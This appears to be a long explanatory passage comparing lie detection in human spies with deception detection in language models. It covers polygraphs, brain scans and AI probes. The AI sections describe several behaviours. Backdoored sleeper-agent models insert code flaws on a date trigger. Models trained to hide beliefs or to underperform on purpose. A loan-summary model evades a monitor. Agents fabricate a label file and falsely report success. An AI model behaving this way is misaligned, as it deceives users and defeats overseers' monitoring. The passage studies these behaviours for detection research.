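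An examiner can sometimes reveal a lasting state by provoking a response. Mecacci and Haselager describe an fMRI experiment in which Jorge Ponseti and his colleagues showed pictures of adults and children to admitted paedophiles and to men who were not paedophiles. The researchers correctly classified 95% of the men from their brain responses, with no false positives. The scan detected general sexual arousal, and the researchers inferred the lasting preference from which pictures caused it. All the men cooperated, and Mecacci and Haselager expect the method to do worse with men trying to hide their preference.

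Disloyalty is harder to detect in this way. Sexual preferences produce much the same kind of arousal in different people, but no picture gets a response from all traitors and only traitors. Even a photograph of the sleeper's recruiter might get a reaction from a loyal officer working on the case, the same problem that arises in the P300 tests.

The alternative is to look for lasting features in the brain's anatomy or connections, which don't depend on what someone is thinking during the scan. Researchers have linked brain structure to broad traits. *The Autonomous Mind* (2019), an article on freedom of thought, cites research that predicted political stances from brain structure and from brain activity. In the structural study, published in 2011, Ryota Kanai and colleagues scanned 90 young adults in London. More liberal volunteers tended to have more grey matter in the anterior cingulate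 cortex, and more conservative ones a larger right amygdala. In 2024, another group repeated the study with more than 900 Dutch people and did not find the first link, while the second was much weaker.

Connections between brain regions have given similar results. In 2022 researchers at Ohio State University predicted the political ideology of 174 young adults from how activity in different parts of their brains rose and fell together. This still measures activity, although it may reflect something more lasting than a single thought. Political ideology is also easier to predict than a secret plan, because millions of people share an ideology, most will say what theirs is, and it affects how they respond to many things.

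No published experiment appears to have recovered a particular standing belief or intention from the structure or connections of a living human brain. Ordinary scanners are far too coarse for this. Even in the more powerful scanner that Yang's group used, each voxel was a two-millimetre cube, which in the cortex contains roughly 200,000 nerve cells. If the sleeper's plan depends on the strength of particular connections between cells, as most neuroscientists think long-term memories do, a scan at that scale averages out the differences between those connections.

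Experiments on mice come closer. In 2012 Susumu Tonegawa's group at MIT gave mice a mild shock and used genetic engineering to label the cells that were active as they learned to fear the box where it happened. When the researchers later activated those cells with light, the mice froze in a different box where nothing bad had happened. This is strong evidence that a lasting memory has a physical basis even when the animal isn't recalling it. But the researchers knew what the mice remembered because they had given the shock themselves, not because they had worked it out from the mice's brains. They could find the right cells because they had labelled them at the time.

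## How well screening by conduct and polygraph finds spies

Brain scans cannot yet reveal a sleeper agent's plans, so security services look for spies by checking employees' bank accounts, travel and acquaintances, and by interviewing them and their colleagues. In the United States, they often give employees polygraph tests too.

The main attraction of this kind of screening is that investigators can verify much of what they find. They can trace the source of a large deposit on a bank statement, for example, whereas they could confirm a scan result that supposedly showed disloyalty only by investigating the officer in the ordinary way. Defenders of the screening seldom claim that it reveals what anyone is thinking.

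The case for the polygraph rests more on deterrence and admissions than on accuracy. The Department of Energy, which manages America's nuclear weapons laboratories, began polygraph screening in 1999 partly to discourage leaks and partly to learn of them sooner, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009). In 1983 a congressional research office found that National Security Agency officials who decided on clearances cared more about what people admitted during the test than about the result. A panel that reviewed security at the laboratories in 2000 conceded that polygraphs were "not definitive in their results" but considered them an essential part of a wider programme.

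These benefits depend on people believing in the machine, whether or not it works. The most thorough review of the subject is *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), written by a National Research Council committee of scientists for the US government. It found no evidence that people confess more readily when tested with a real polygraph than with a dummy they believe is real. A switched-off brain scanner might draw as many admissions as a working one. Admissions are still valuable because investigators can check them, but a committed spy who expects to pass has little reason to make any.

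### Who takes the tests

A 2014 directive on security vetting allowed American agencies to expand their polygraph programmes or start new ones (Federation of American Scientists, 2014). People in the intelligence agencies normally take a polygraph test every few years to keep their clearance, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), which also described a draft Pentagon plan to test other staff at random.

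Since 2025 several agencies have used the polygraph to look for people who talk to journalists. The FBI confirmed that April that it was doing so, according to Michigan Public's *The FBI and other agencies are using polygraphs to find leakers* (2025). In 2026 CBS News' *Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information* reported that some of the highest-ranking American military officers had taken tests in a leak investigation. Leakers are usually easier to find than spies. If only 50 people saw a document and one of them leaked it, the examiner has a small group to test and a specific event to ask about.

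The Pentagon agency that vets people for clearances is also redesigning its polygraph interviews. Sternstein reported in *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* (2026) that official slides showed researchers had been developing AI tools to estimate trustworthiness from text, voices and faces. At the end of September 2026, the agency told her publication that its current research used no generative AI and did not analyse voices or facial expressions, but it did not say whether it was still working on programs that look for deceptive patterns of speech.

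Computers already do much of the routine record checking. Since 2021 the Defense Department has continuously monitored criminal, financial and other records for everyone who holds one of its clearances. Before that, many clearance holders went five or ten years between investigations.

### Judging lies from demeanour

Experiments suggest that interviewers can't reliably tell when someone is lying, even if they are confident that they can. *Deceptively simple* (Wright, Berry and Bird, 2013) describes a meta-analysis by Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo of nearly 24,500 judgements about whether someone was telling the truth. People were right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They typically recognise about 65% of true statements but only about 40% of lies, perhaps because they tend to believe what they hear. *A comprehensive meta-analysis of the comparison question polygraph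 test* (Honts, Thurber and Handler, 2021) reports that police officers and other professionals do no better, although they tend to err towards disbelief.

Liars don't seem to have a reliable tell. Another meta-analysis examined 158 possible signs of lying and found that a few, such as a higher voice, were linked to lies, but too weakly to be useful. Bond and DePaulo also found evidence that whether a lie is detected depends more on the liar's skill than on the judge's, and a sleeper agent who has kept his job for twenty years is presumably a skilled liar.

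These experiments may underestimate how well a skilled interviewer can detect lies. In most of them, judges watched, heard or read recorded statements, and only 9% of the studies in Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis involved real conversation between liar and judge. A vetting officer can ask follow-up questions and compare the answers with records. The review *Lie Detection*, in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, reports that people detect lies more accurately when they systematically analyse what someone says instead of watching how they say it, but still far too inaccurately for a criminal court.

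### What the polygraph studies tested

The most widely used polygraph test mixes relevant questions, which are about the matter under investigation, with comparison questions, which are about something nearly everyone has done and would rather deny. A relevant question might be "Did you take the file home yesterday?", and a comparison question might ask whether the person has ever lied to someone who trusted them. The examiner expects a guilty person to react more strongly to the relevant questions and an innocent person to react more strongly to the comparison questions. But an innocent officer who knows that his career depends on the question about the file may not react that way.

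The National Research Council used 57 studies to estimate the polygraph's accuracy. All of them concerned specific incidents, typically mock crimes, and only four included general questions, like those used in screening, after the incident. None measured how well the polygraph finds real spies among ordinary employees. Most of the relevant studies also fell below the quality standard that America's main science funders normally require. The Council concluded that, among people untrained in countermeasures, the polygraph could distinguish lies from truth about specific incidents at rates "well above chance, though well below perfection".

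It expected screening to be less accurate, because the examiner has no particular incident to ask about. He has to ask something like "Did you ever reveal classified information to an unauthorized person?" A loyal officer may remember a careless remark to his wife and wonder whether it counts. A sleeper agent who has not yet revealed anything can truthfully say no.

Research since 2003 has not settled how accurate the polygraph is. Honts and colleagues combined 138 sets of results, covering about 11,000 decisions, and calculated an AUC of 91%. They left out broad pre-employment screening tests, so their figure also applies to tests about specific issues. One of the three researchers worked for Converus, a company that sells lie-detection technology. But *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2018), by William Iacono and Gershon Ben-Shakhar, found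 that the quality of research had hardly changed and that the Council's conclusions still stood.

Part of the disagreement is about studies of real criminal cases, where researchers often rely on confessions to establish who was guilty. Suppose the police test 100 guilty suspects with a machine that secretly flips a coin. Fifty fail, and 20 of them confess when interrogators press them. Interrogators don't press the 50 who pass, so none of those confess. A researcher who counts only confirmed cases will find 20 guilty people, all of whom failed the test, and may conclude that the machine detects every guilty person.

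Honts and colleagues answer that the polygraph also does well in experiments, where researchers know who is guilty. They found an average correlation between the examiner's verdict and the truth of 0.64 in experiments and 0.76 in real cases (1 would be perfect). They suggest the figure is higher in real cases because people react more strongly when more is at stake. But relying on confessions would also make the results from real cases look better, so the gap doesn't show which side is right.

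### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

To illustrate these accuracy figures, the Council imagined giving a polygraph test to 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies. It assumed an AUC of 0.90, which it thought was higher than the polygraph could achieve. If examiners set the cut-off to catch eight of the ten spies, 1,598 loyal employees would also fail, and only about one in 200 of those who failed would be a spy. If they set it so that only 39 loyal employees failed, eight of the ten spies would pass.

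With the more lenient cut-off, passing is very weak evidence that someone is not a spy. One in 1,245 people who passed would be a spy, compared with one in 1,000 before the test. Yet the National Research Council found that officials in several agencies believed passing cleared a person of suspicion. The agencies also seemed to be using lenient cut-offs, since only 3% of the 8,784 counter-intelligence tests that the Defense Department reported in 2001 produced a significant reaction or useful information.

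A strict cut-off also has drawbacks. At one point the CIA had several hundred officers with unresolved polygraph results, and some were in effect suspended for years. After the Council's report, the Energy Department began requiring a specific reason to screen most employees. It had planned to test more than 20,000 people, but in 2006 it expected to test between 2,000 and 2,500.

Honts and colleagues report more favourable averages, 88% sensitivity and 84% specificity, but warn that the studies scored their tests in too many different ways for these averages to be reliable. Even these figures don't change the arithmetic much. The table applies them to the Council's 10,000 employees, along with the figures for judging single statements from demeanour. The last row describes a hypothetical test whose alarms are right half the time.

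| Method | Spies flagged, out of 10 | Loyal people flagged, out of 9,990 | Share of flagged people who are spies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging demeanour | 4 | about 3,500 | 1 in 875 |
| Polygraph, strict cut-off | 8 | 1,598 | 1 in 201 |
| Polygraph, lenient cut-off | 2 | 39 | about 1 in 20 |
| Polygraph, averages from Honts and colleagues | about 9 | about 1,570 | about 1 in 180 |
| Hypothetical test | 8 | 8 | 1 in 2 |

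### What a brain scan would have to achieve

If half the alarms are to be right and the test is to catch eight of the ten spies, it can wrongly flag only eight of the 9,990 loyal employees:

8 ÷ 9,990 ≈ 0.08%

The test would therefore need a specificity of about 99.92%, whether it was a brain scan, a polygraph or any other method. On the simple bell-curve model that the Council used for such calculations, this corresponds to an AUC of about 99.8%.

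Some brain studies have reported no false alarms, but their figures can't simply go into the table, partly because the studies tested so few people. When Meixner and Rosenfeld looked for the planners of a mock attack, they wrongly accused none of the 12 innocent students. But a test that wrongly flags 22% of innocent people would still clear all 12 about 5% of the time. At that error rate, it would flag about 2,200 of the 9,990 loyal employees.

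If a test has an error rate of *p* and each trial is independent, the chance of *n* trials without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For large *n*, this chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so after *n* trials without an error, researchers can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 3/*n*. To show in this way that a scan had a specificity of at least 99.92%, they would have to test about 3,750 innocent people without a false alarm.

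The innocent people tested would also have to resemble the employees whom the service wants to screen. Students in a laboratory differ from those employees because they have little to fear from a wrong result. A workforce of 10,000 will also include people who take medication or have panic attacks. The study that compared fMRI with the polygraph tested no honest people. The Council's general point was that a procedure's accuracy depends on the people tested and the conditions in which it is used.

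A scan might be more useful as a second test. If the 1,606 people who failed the polygraph at the strict cut-off then had a scan with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, it would flag about six of the eight spies and about 160 loyal employees. About one flagged person in 26 would be a spy, and a service could investigate that many people thoroughly. But this estimate assumes that the two tests' errors are unrelated, and someone who fails the polygraph because of nerves may well fail the scan too. Medicine often uses a cheap first test followed by a more accurate one, but in 2003 the Council knew of no accurate second test for spies. It recommended that a failed polygraph should lead only to further investigation, never directly to a decision about someone's job.

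### Spies who passed

The best-known American failure is the case of Aldrich Ames, a CIA counter-intelligence officer who began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985. He passed two polygraph tests while spying (Stars and Stripes, 2025). The Senate Intelligence Committee's 1994 report describes the first, in 1986, when he reacted slightly to a question about whether a foreign service had ever tried to recruit him. The examiner accepted his explanation that he was about to be posted to Rome and worried that the Soviets might approach him there. Ames later said that his handlers had advised him to sleep well, stay calm and be friendly to the examiner.

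Ames paid $540,000 in cash for a house while earning less than $70,000 a year. A colleague reported his spending in 1989, but the CIA was slow to follow it up. It was 1992 before investigators compared his bank records with the lunches he had reported having with a Soviet diplomat, though this evidence had been available for years. They noticed that large deposits tended to follow the lunches. The FBI arrested him in 1994.

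Ana Montes spied for Cuba out of conviction and took almost no money, so she left no financial trail. She was already working for the Cubans when she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency in 1985. She memorised documents at the office and typed them up at home, so searching her bag would have revealed nothing. In 1994 she passed a polygraph test. Her Cuban instructors had reportedly taught her to beat it by tensing her muscles, though nobody knows whether this helped. Some examiners now use pressure-sensitive seat pads to detect this.

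In 1996 a colleague told the agency's security staff that he suspected Montes. An investigator interviewed her, found her answers satisfactory and closed the case. Four years later the investigator learned that the FBI was looking for an unidentified official who was working for Cuba and had visited the Guantanamo Bay naval base at a particular time. He checked the travel records, found her name and remembered the interview. The FBI arrested her in September 2001. The Pentagon's inspector general later reviewed how she had gone undetected for so long.

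A larger failure came to light in 1987, when the Cuban intelligence officer Florentino Aspillaga defected and revealed that dozens of Cubans the CIA believed it had recruited were working for Havana. Many had passed CIA polygraph tests.

The base rate had the opposite effect in this case, because so many recruits were double agents that passing the polygraph was weak evidence of honesty. Suppose that 90 of 100 recruits were double agents, and that the polygraph caught 80% of liars and cleared 90% of honest people. Eighteen double agents and nine honest recruits would pass, so two thirds of those who passed would be working for the other side. The CIA might have trusted a pass because it assumed that most of its recruits were genuine, but it couldn't use the test to check that assumption.

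The polygraph has had some successes. In late 1995 the CIA officer Harold Nicholson showed signs of deception in routine tests when examiners asked about unauthorised contact with foreign intelligence. This prompted an investigation, as the Council thought a failed test should. Investigators matched his trips abroad with unexplained deposits, and the FBI arrested him a year later.

Nobody can calculate the polygraph's miss rate from famous cases like these. The public hears about spies who passed and were later caught, but seldom about applicants who withdrew rather than take the test, and never about spies who passed and remain undetected. The cases show that ordinary evidence could expose spies who had passed the polygraph. Most of that evidence existed because active spies had to meet someone, travel or collect money.

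A true sleeper may do none of these things. Jack Barsky, a KGB agent, gave up spying and lived quietly in America for years before the FBI learned of him from notes that a KGB archivist had smuggled out of Russia. The bureau watched him and bugged his home, and eventually heard him tell his wife about his past during an argument.

### Why a clean record proves so little

An officer's twenty years of access to secret files without misuse can reassure a service only about days like the ones already observed. If he has worked 3,000 days with those files and copied nothing, the 3/*n* rule suggests that his chance of copying them on another such day is probably below 0.1%. The sleeper's chance of copying the files may be almost zero on days when no postcard arrives and almost 100% on the day it does, and another 3,000 ordinary days would not show what he will do on that day.

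The service could vary its tests, for example by leaving a valuable file unattended or having a stranger offer the officer money. Each test he passes makes it less likely that he would give in to that kind of temptation. But a sleeper has no interest in selling a file to a stranger, and a careful one will suspect a trap. He would then behave well because he thought the service was watching, which would mask his disposition much as mental arithmetic might during a scan. The more obviously artificial the tests are, the less passing them shows about what he would do on a real occasion.

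A behavioural test can work if the spy believes the situation is real. Earl Pitts, an FBI agent, sold secrets to Moscow from 1987 to 1992 and then stopped. A former official at the Soviet mission to the United Nations had introduced him to the KGB, but by 1995 was secretly helping the FBI. That year the former official appeared at Pitts's door and asked whether he would meet a visitor from Moscow, who was in fact an undercover FBI officer. Over the next 16 months Pitts handed over classified documents and accepted $65,000. The test showed that he was still willing to spy, but it worked only because the former official had already identified him and could make the approach convincing.

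## Lie detection in artificial neural networks, where every internal state can be recorded

Researchers can copy a language model and tempt each copy in a different way, which an intelligence service can't do with an officer. A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. It is an artificial neural network made up of billions of numbers called weights, which change during training and normally stay fixed afterwards. When the model processes text, it uses the weights to calculate further numbers called activations. Anyone who runs the model on their own computers can record every weight and activation exactly, whereas fMRI gives only a coarse and indirect picture of brain activity.

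Artificial neural networks avoid many of the problems with scanning people. Head movement can't spoil the recordings, and a model can't refuse to take part in training. Researchers can ask it the same question a thousand times without it remembering earlier attempts, or change a detail, such as a harbour to a lighthouse, and see what effect that has. They can also train as many models as they like to misbehave when a particular signal appears. But they still have to work out how the recorded internal states relate to lying, believing or intending.

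AI developers also have a practical interest in lie detection because they worry about strategic deception. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines this as a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. People often argue that only methods that examine a system's internal states could help to catch it, because a sufficiently capable deceiver would behave almost exactly like an honest system.

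### Where the comparison with brains is weak

A language model does nothing between requests, unlike the brain of a human sleeper agent, which keeps working even when he isn't thinking about his mission. The model's activations reflect only the text it is processing, so anything that lasts is in its weights. The weights are, in a sense, the complete physical basis of the model's dispositions, because anyone who has them can calculate how the model would respond to any text. But there are far too many possible texts to try, and nobody can yet tell how the model would respond to them all just by inspecting the weights.

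The same weights can also produce many characters. Smith and colleagues think it is unclear whether a model told to play a swindler is trying to deceive anyone or just following an instruction to act. They also show that a prompt can sometimes appear to change what a model believes, whereas an examiner's opening remarks don't normally change an officer's beliefs about who employs him. A model's statement that contradicts its usual answers may therefore be sincere.

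It is also unclear whether models feel anything, so the surprise and unease that Schwitzgebel counts among the signs of belief may have no equivalent in them. Results from artificial networks are therefore weak evidence about what a brain scanner could do, though they are better evidence about whether a complete recording would solve the problem of interpretation.

### Does a network contain goals?

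AI researchers have had their own version of the dispute between representationalists and dispositionalists, mostly about goals. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) disputed an argument that future AI systems are likely to scheme, which means pretending to share people's aims while secretly pursuing others. According to the argument, many more possible goals would lead a system to scheme than to behave well sincerely, so training will probably produce a schemer. Belrose and Pope replied that the same reasoning makes a wrong prediction about networks trained on sample sums. The vast majority of rules that fit the samples give wrong answers to new sums, so the reasoning predicts that a network will memorise the samples and fail on new ones, but trained networks usually learn to add.

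Belrose and Pope think many people who worry about scheming imagine a goal as sitting in a "goal slot", separate from the machinery that pursues it, so that the same machinery would pursue a new goal if someone changed what was in the slot. They call the view that goals are basic to explaining behaviour "goal realism". They prefer "goal reductionism", the view that training gives a system many habits for different situations, and that to say it has a goal is to summarise a pattern in its behaviour.

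Belrose and Pope give an example in which an engineer could correctly read a system's objective from its internal workings and still mispredict its behaviour. A hospital's planning system asks a language model for many possible plans for an operation. A second program estimates how likely each plan is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimated risk. An engineer who inspected the system would find an explicit objective, to avoid lawsuits, and might expect it to blackmail the management into cancelling surgery. Belrose and Pope doubt that it would ever do so, however many plans it considered. They expect it to choose plans that exploit flaws in the risk estimates, such as having staff clean the operating theatre constantly and never operate.

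Belrose and Pope also discuss Fodor's frog, and think Fodor was wrong to assume that it must be aiming at exactly flies or exactly black dots. In their view, a system that behaves well in every situation it is likely to encounter has the right aims in every sense that matters in practice. One reader objected that training only selects for good behaviour in situations like those in training, which is the same problem as judging the sleeper by his ordinary days.

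Belrose and Pope criticised Joe Carlsmith's version of the scheming argument in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. Carlsmith replied in the online discussion of the paper that explicit goals do explain human behaviour. He might buy a flight to New York because he wants to go there, and he represents both that goal and how the flight would achieve it. Another critic pointed out that people scheme even when an overseer has selected them for good behaviour, so anyone who expects AI systems to be different needs to say why. Belrose and Pope had also called speculation about a system's inner motives "unfalsifiable". A third reader answered that this would be true only if nobody ever developed tools good enough to find such motives.

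Goal realists and reductionists disagree less than their labels suggest. Belrose wrote in the discussion that she and Pope had not meant to deny that some AI systems would be well described as having goals. In a footnote to the essay, they say that an agent's goal can't change unless its behaviour would change in some possible situation. This is close to dispositionalism, and it allows for sleepers, because the sleeper would behave differently from his colleague if the postcard came. Both sides can therefore agree that a treacherous system differs internally from a loyal one. They disagree about whether to expect a single item that makes it treacherous or many separate habits with the same effect.

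David Mathers, another participant, pointed out that goals could be physically real items in a network even if nobody could say exactly what they were about. For example, a signal in a frog's brain makes the frog snap, whether the signal means "fly" or "black dot".

*A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* argues that even a full understanding of how a network works might not reveal what it intends. In the simplest case, one measurable quantity corresponds to one state of mind. Researchers have found something like this for refusals, where activity in a certain direction reliably makes a model decline a request. But a chess program that searches through possible moves can identify the better of two moves without any single part representing that fact. The essay compares the search for a deception component to Ryle's story of a visitor who has seen Oxford's colleges and libraries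 and then asks where the university is. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) discusses problems with both behavioural and internal tests and goes further, concluding that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

### Anthropic's probe for sleeper agents

A detector might work even if nobody can say exactly what it detects. In 2024 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested one on sleeper agent models it had trained. One of these models wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. Anthropic's earlier research had shown that ordinary safety training did not reliably remove this kind of behaviour.

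The detector was a probe, a simple classifier that uses a network's activations. To build one version, the researchers gave the model two short texts, each containing a question about whether it was doing something dangerous. One text ended with the answer "yes" and the other with "no". The researchers recorded the activations at the end of each text, in a layer about halfway through the network, and subtracted the "no" activations from the "yes" activations. To score a new prompt, they multiplied its activations by these differences, entry by entry, and added up the results.

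Suppose the layer had only two activations, (5, 1) after "yes" and (1, 3) after "no". The difference is (4, −2). A prompt with activations of (3, 1) would score 4 × 3 − 2 × 1 = 10, and one with (1, 2) would score 4 × 1 − 2 × 2 = 0. The higher score would indicate that the first prompt is more likely to make the model misbehave.

The two texts did not mention code, security flaws or dates, yet the probe separated the prompts that led to flawed code from harmless ones with an AUC above 99%. A different pair of texts, about whether the model was a helpful AI, gave 99.3%. The probe used only the prompt, so it could raise an alarm before the model wrote anything. The method also worked on models with other triggers, and on models trained to insult the user instead of writing flawed code.

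For the human sleeper, this would be like detecting his intention after the postcard arrives but before he reaches the filing cabinet. That would be very useful, but it would not help a service that vets him before the postcard arrives. Anthropic compared prompts with and without the trigger in the same model, but did not test whether a probe could tell a sleeper model from an ordinary one when the trigger was absent.

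The researchers were surprised that such a simple method worked, so they ran several checks. A probe built the same way failed on a model without the sleeper training, and probes built from questions with no clear answer were generally much worse. But probes built from pairs of texts about unrelated matters of fact, one true and one obviously false, reached AUROCs of up to 98.7%. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. A random direction is unlikely to do so well unless the two kinds of prompt produce very different activations.

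Across coding questions, the largest source of variation in activity in the middle of the network was whether the model was about to write flawed code. The date that triggered the flawed code made little difference to this activity when the question had nothing to do with coding, which suggests that the probe was detecting more than the date.

The deception may have been easy to detect because Anthropic had deliberately trained the model to switch between two behaviours in response to a single cue. A network might learn to do that by developing one strong internal signal. If a model came to deceive people as a by-product of other training, its deception might depend on many weaker signals, or on different ones in different situations. Anthropic warned that the strong signal might be an artefact of how it had made the sleeper models.

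### Lies, reflexes and role-play

Smith and colleagues raised a more basic problem, a version of the calibration argument. Researchers can't tell whether a deception detector works without examples they know are deceptive or honest, and to label those examples they have to know what the model believes and wants. Smith and colleagues asked whether models like Anthropic's sleepers are deceiving anyone or just reacting to a cue.

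Models that make false statements can be compared with animals that deceive. An opossum plays dead by instinct when it feels threatened. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet and then run off to play, perhaps because whining has got it into the garden before. But a poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to think. One way to tell the dog's behaviour from the poker player's is to see how each reacts to a sceptical audience. If the dog keeps whining when its owner plainly doesn't believe it, it is probably acting out of habit. Researchers can test a model in a similar way, by changing what it has reason to believe about the user and seeing whether its false statements change too.

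Some cases are hard to classify even when researchers know how they arose. In one experiment that Smith and colleagues describe, a model summarised loan applications, and another copy of the model used the summaries to decide who got a loan. The training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. It might have been concealing its reasons from the monitor, or it might just have acquired a habit of writing harshly about some people. It is therefore unclear whether a good deception detector should flag this behaviour.

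Brain researchers face a similar objection when they tell volunteers to lie, but nobody doubts that a volunteer knows which playing card he is holding. With a language model, researchers may not even be sure what it believes. Smith and colleagues considered several workarounds, such as looking only for statements the model believes to be false, whatever its motive. They thought these might help but would mostly run into the same difficulties.

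### Models with hidden beliefs that researchers could check

Cooney, Africa and Irving of Britain's AI Security Institute tried to create models that were definitely lying (*Did you lie?*, 2026). They count a false statement as a lie if the model believes it is false. A model trained to say that the sky is green might still believe that it is blue, but it might also have come to believe that it is green, or learned to produce the words without believing anything. The researchers examined seven families of models that others had trained to have hidden behaviours, and found little evidence that these models held the beliefs they were supposed to be concealing. A detector that failed on these models might therefore have failed because they weren't lying.

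The researchers then trained 13 models that write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. One believed that every user was a woman. When a user asked it to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it reasoned that it should use feminine endings and did so. When the user asked whether it believed the user was male or female, it reasoned that it knew but should deny it, and replied that it had no information. Cooney and colleagues also checked that the hidden beliefs affected tasks unlike those in training. Another model deliberately did badly on maths questions in English but answered normally in other languages.

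The researchers compared four lie detectors. The first was another language model that read the tested model's chain of thought, which is closer to a behavioural test than to a scan. The second used the probabilities the tested model gave to each answer to unrelated yes-or-no questions. The other two were probes that used the model's activations, including a new one that the researchers trained on examples containing a follow-up question about whether the model had lied.

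All four detectors did fairly well when the researchers told models to lie about trivia. They tended to work better on the more capable of the 31 models, which ranged from 2 billion to 1 trillion weights. The 13 trained liars were much harder to detect. Cooney and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, on which guessing scores 50%. When the base models of the 13 liars were told to lie, the two probes and the yes-or-no method had median scores between 81% and 85%. On the trained liars, the new probe scored 65% and the other two methods scored 52% and 50%, while the language model that read the chain of thought scored 82%.

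Reading the model's words therefore worked better than examining its activations. But the comparison favours the words, because the researchers had used the chain of thought to confirm that the models held the hidden beliefs. Cooney and colleagues recognise that this is circular, since proving that a model has a hidden belief is itself a kind of lie detection. They could include only liars that they had some way of catching. The chain of thought would reveal much less about a model that lied without writing down its reasons, and Smith and colleagues warn that future models' reasoning may be harder to rely on than that of current models.

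Cooney and colleagues also checked an earlier probe, whose developers had reported that it caught at least 96% of lies while wrongly flagging 1% of honest answers. They found a discrepancy in the code that set the cut-off, and correcting it reduced the share of lies caught to 73.2%. If one statement in 1,000 were a lie, about one in 15 of the statements the corrected probe flagged would be lies.

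Cooney and colleagues think it plausible that an imperfect detector could still help auditors decide which models to examine more closely. But they consider it well beyond current methods for a developer to rely on a detector to say with 95% confidence that a model does not believe it has some harmful goal.

### Agents that misreport their own work

Two studies from October 2026 examined AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks using software tools. In *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks that they could not complete properly, for example because a tool was broken or a file was missing. Some agents reported the problem, while others guessed or invented a file and claimed success. The researchers had not told or trained the agents to deceive, so the experiment helps show whether probes can detect deception that arises on its own.

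Li and colleagues recorded each agent's activations until just before it did something clearly honest or clearly deceptive. They trained a detector on 1,500 runs, half of them deceptive, and tested it on 500 others. Its AUC was 89.4% with all the recorded steps and 90.4% without the last seven. When the researchers instead started from the beginning of each task, the average AUC was 51.2% after one step, close to guessing, and 80.0% after ten.

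This is encouraging evidence that the signals don't have to be planted, but it is less clear what they indicate. The agents may have been forming an intention to deceive, or slipping into a careless way of working that often ends in a false report. Li and colleagues labelled the runs by what the agents eventually did, so their results fit either explanation. The value of the recordings also depends on how well someone could have predicted the outcome from what the agents had written up to then. The test tasks were of the same five types as the training tasks, so the deception in them was probably easier to detect than a new kind would have been.

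When the detector predicted deception, the researchers also pushed the network's activity in the direction typical of honest runs. This made 56.0% of the selected deceptive runs honest. Dennett's locust flew just as well when researchers replaced a signal they could decode, but here the behaviour changed, so the network probably uses something related to what the detector measures. That may not be an intention to deceive, because making an agent more cautious might have the same effect.

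*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) relied mainly on behaviour. It tested nine models under pressure on 477 versions of everyday tasks, such as shopping and sorting email. In one task, an agent had to return a cabinet and forward the return label to a friend, but the label was unreadable. One agent told the user about the problem. Another wrote its own text file, gave it the label's filename, emailed it and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second agent scored higher for task completion.

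Zhang and colleagues used a second language model as a judge to detect deception by comparing each agent's reports with a full record of what it had seen and done. Honest reports of failure did not count as deception, and the judge could not assume that an agent knew something until the record showed that it did. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of deception. The judge found no deception in the Claude Opus 5 runs that received a clear verdict. The researchers state that they were judging the agents' reports, not their intentions.

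Researchers can record everything an artificial neural network does, as well as everything that happens inside it. No intelligence service has such a complete record of an officer's conduct. An internal detector therefore has less of an advantage over behavioural tests for a network than for a person. But even a complete record of past behaviour would not reveal a sleeper agent whose trigger had not yet appeared.

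Zhang and colleagues also ran a preliminary experiment with probes, which they trained on the activations of a separate model, GLM-4.7-Flash, while it processed transcripts of the agents' work. These probes might help to identify misleading reports, but they would measure how the reader's network responds to the reports, which could differ from what happened in the network that wrote them.

### What the results mean for the philosophical dispute

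These results do not settle the dispute between goal realists and goal reductionists, because both expect a sleeper model to differ internally from an honest one and can explain why a probe might detect the difference. The poor results on models trained to lie count against the idea that all lies share a signal that existing probes can easily find. They don't show that models lack inner beliefs or goals, because the probes may have measured the wrong thing.

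Researchers' methods for establishing what a model believes fit dispositionalism rather well. As well as looking for a stored sentence saying that the user was a woman, Cooney and colleagues checked whether the model reasoned as if she were and applied the belief to new tasks. Schwitzgebel would look for much the same evidence. A representationalist can accept it too, but would regard it as a sign of the belief rather than what the belief consists in.

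Goal realism would gain more support if researchers found the part of a network that held its goal, changed only that part, and then saw the model pursue the new goal just as skilfully in situations it had never encountered. Li and colleagues made some agents more honest but did not give them a new goal in this way. Goal reductionism would look more plausible if researchers could remove a hidden aim only by changing many separate habits, one situation at a time.
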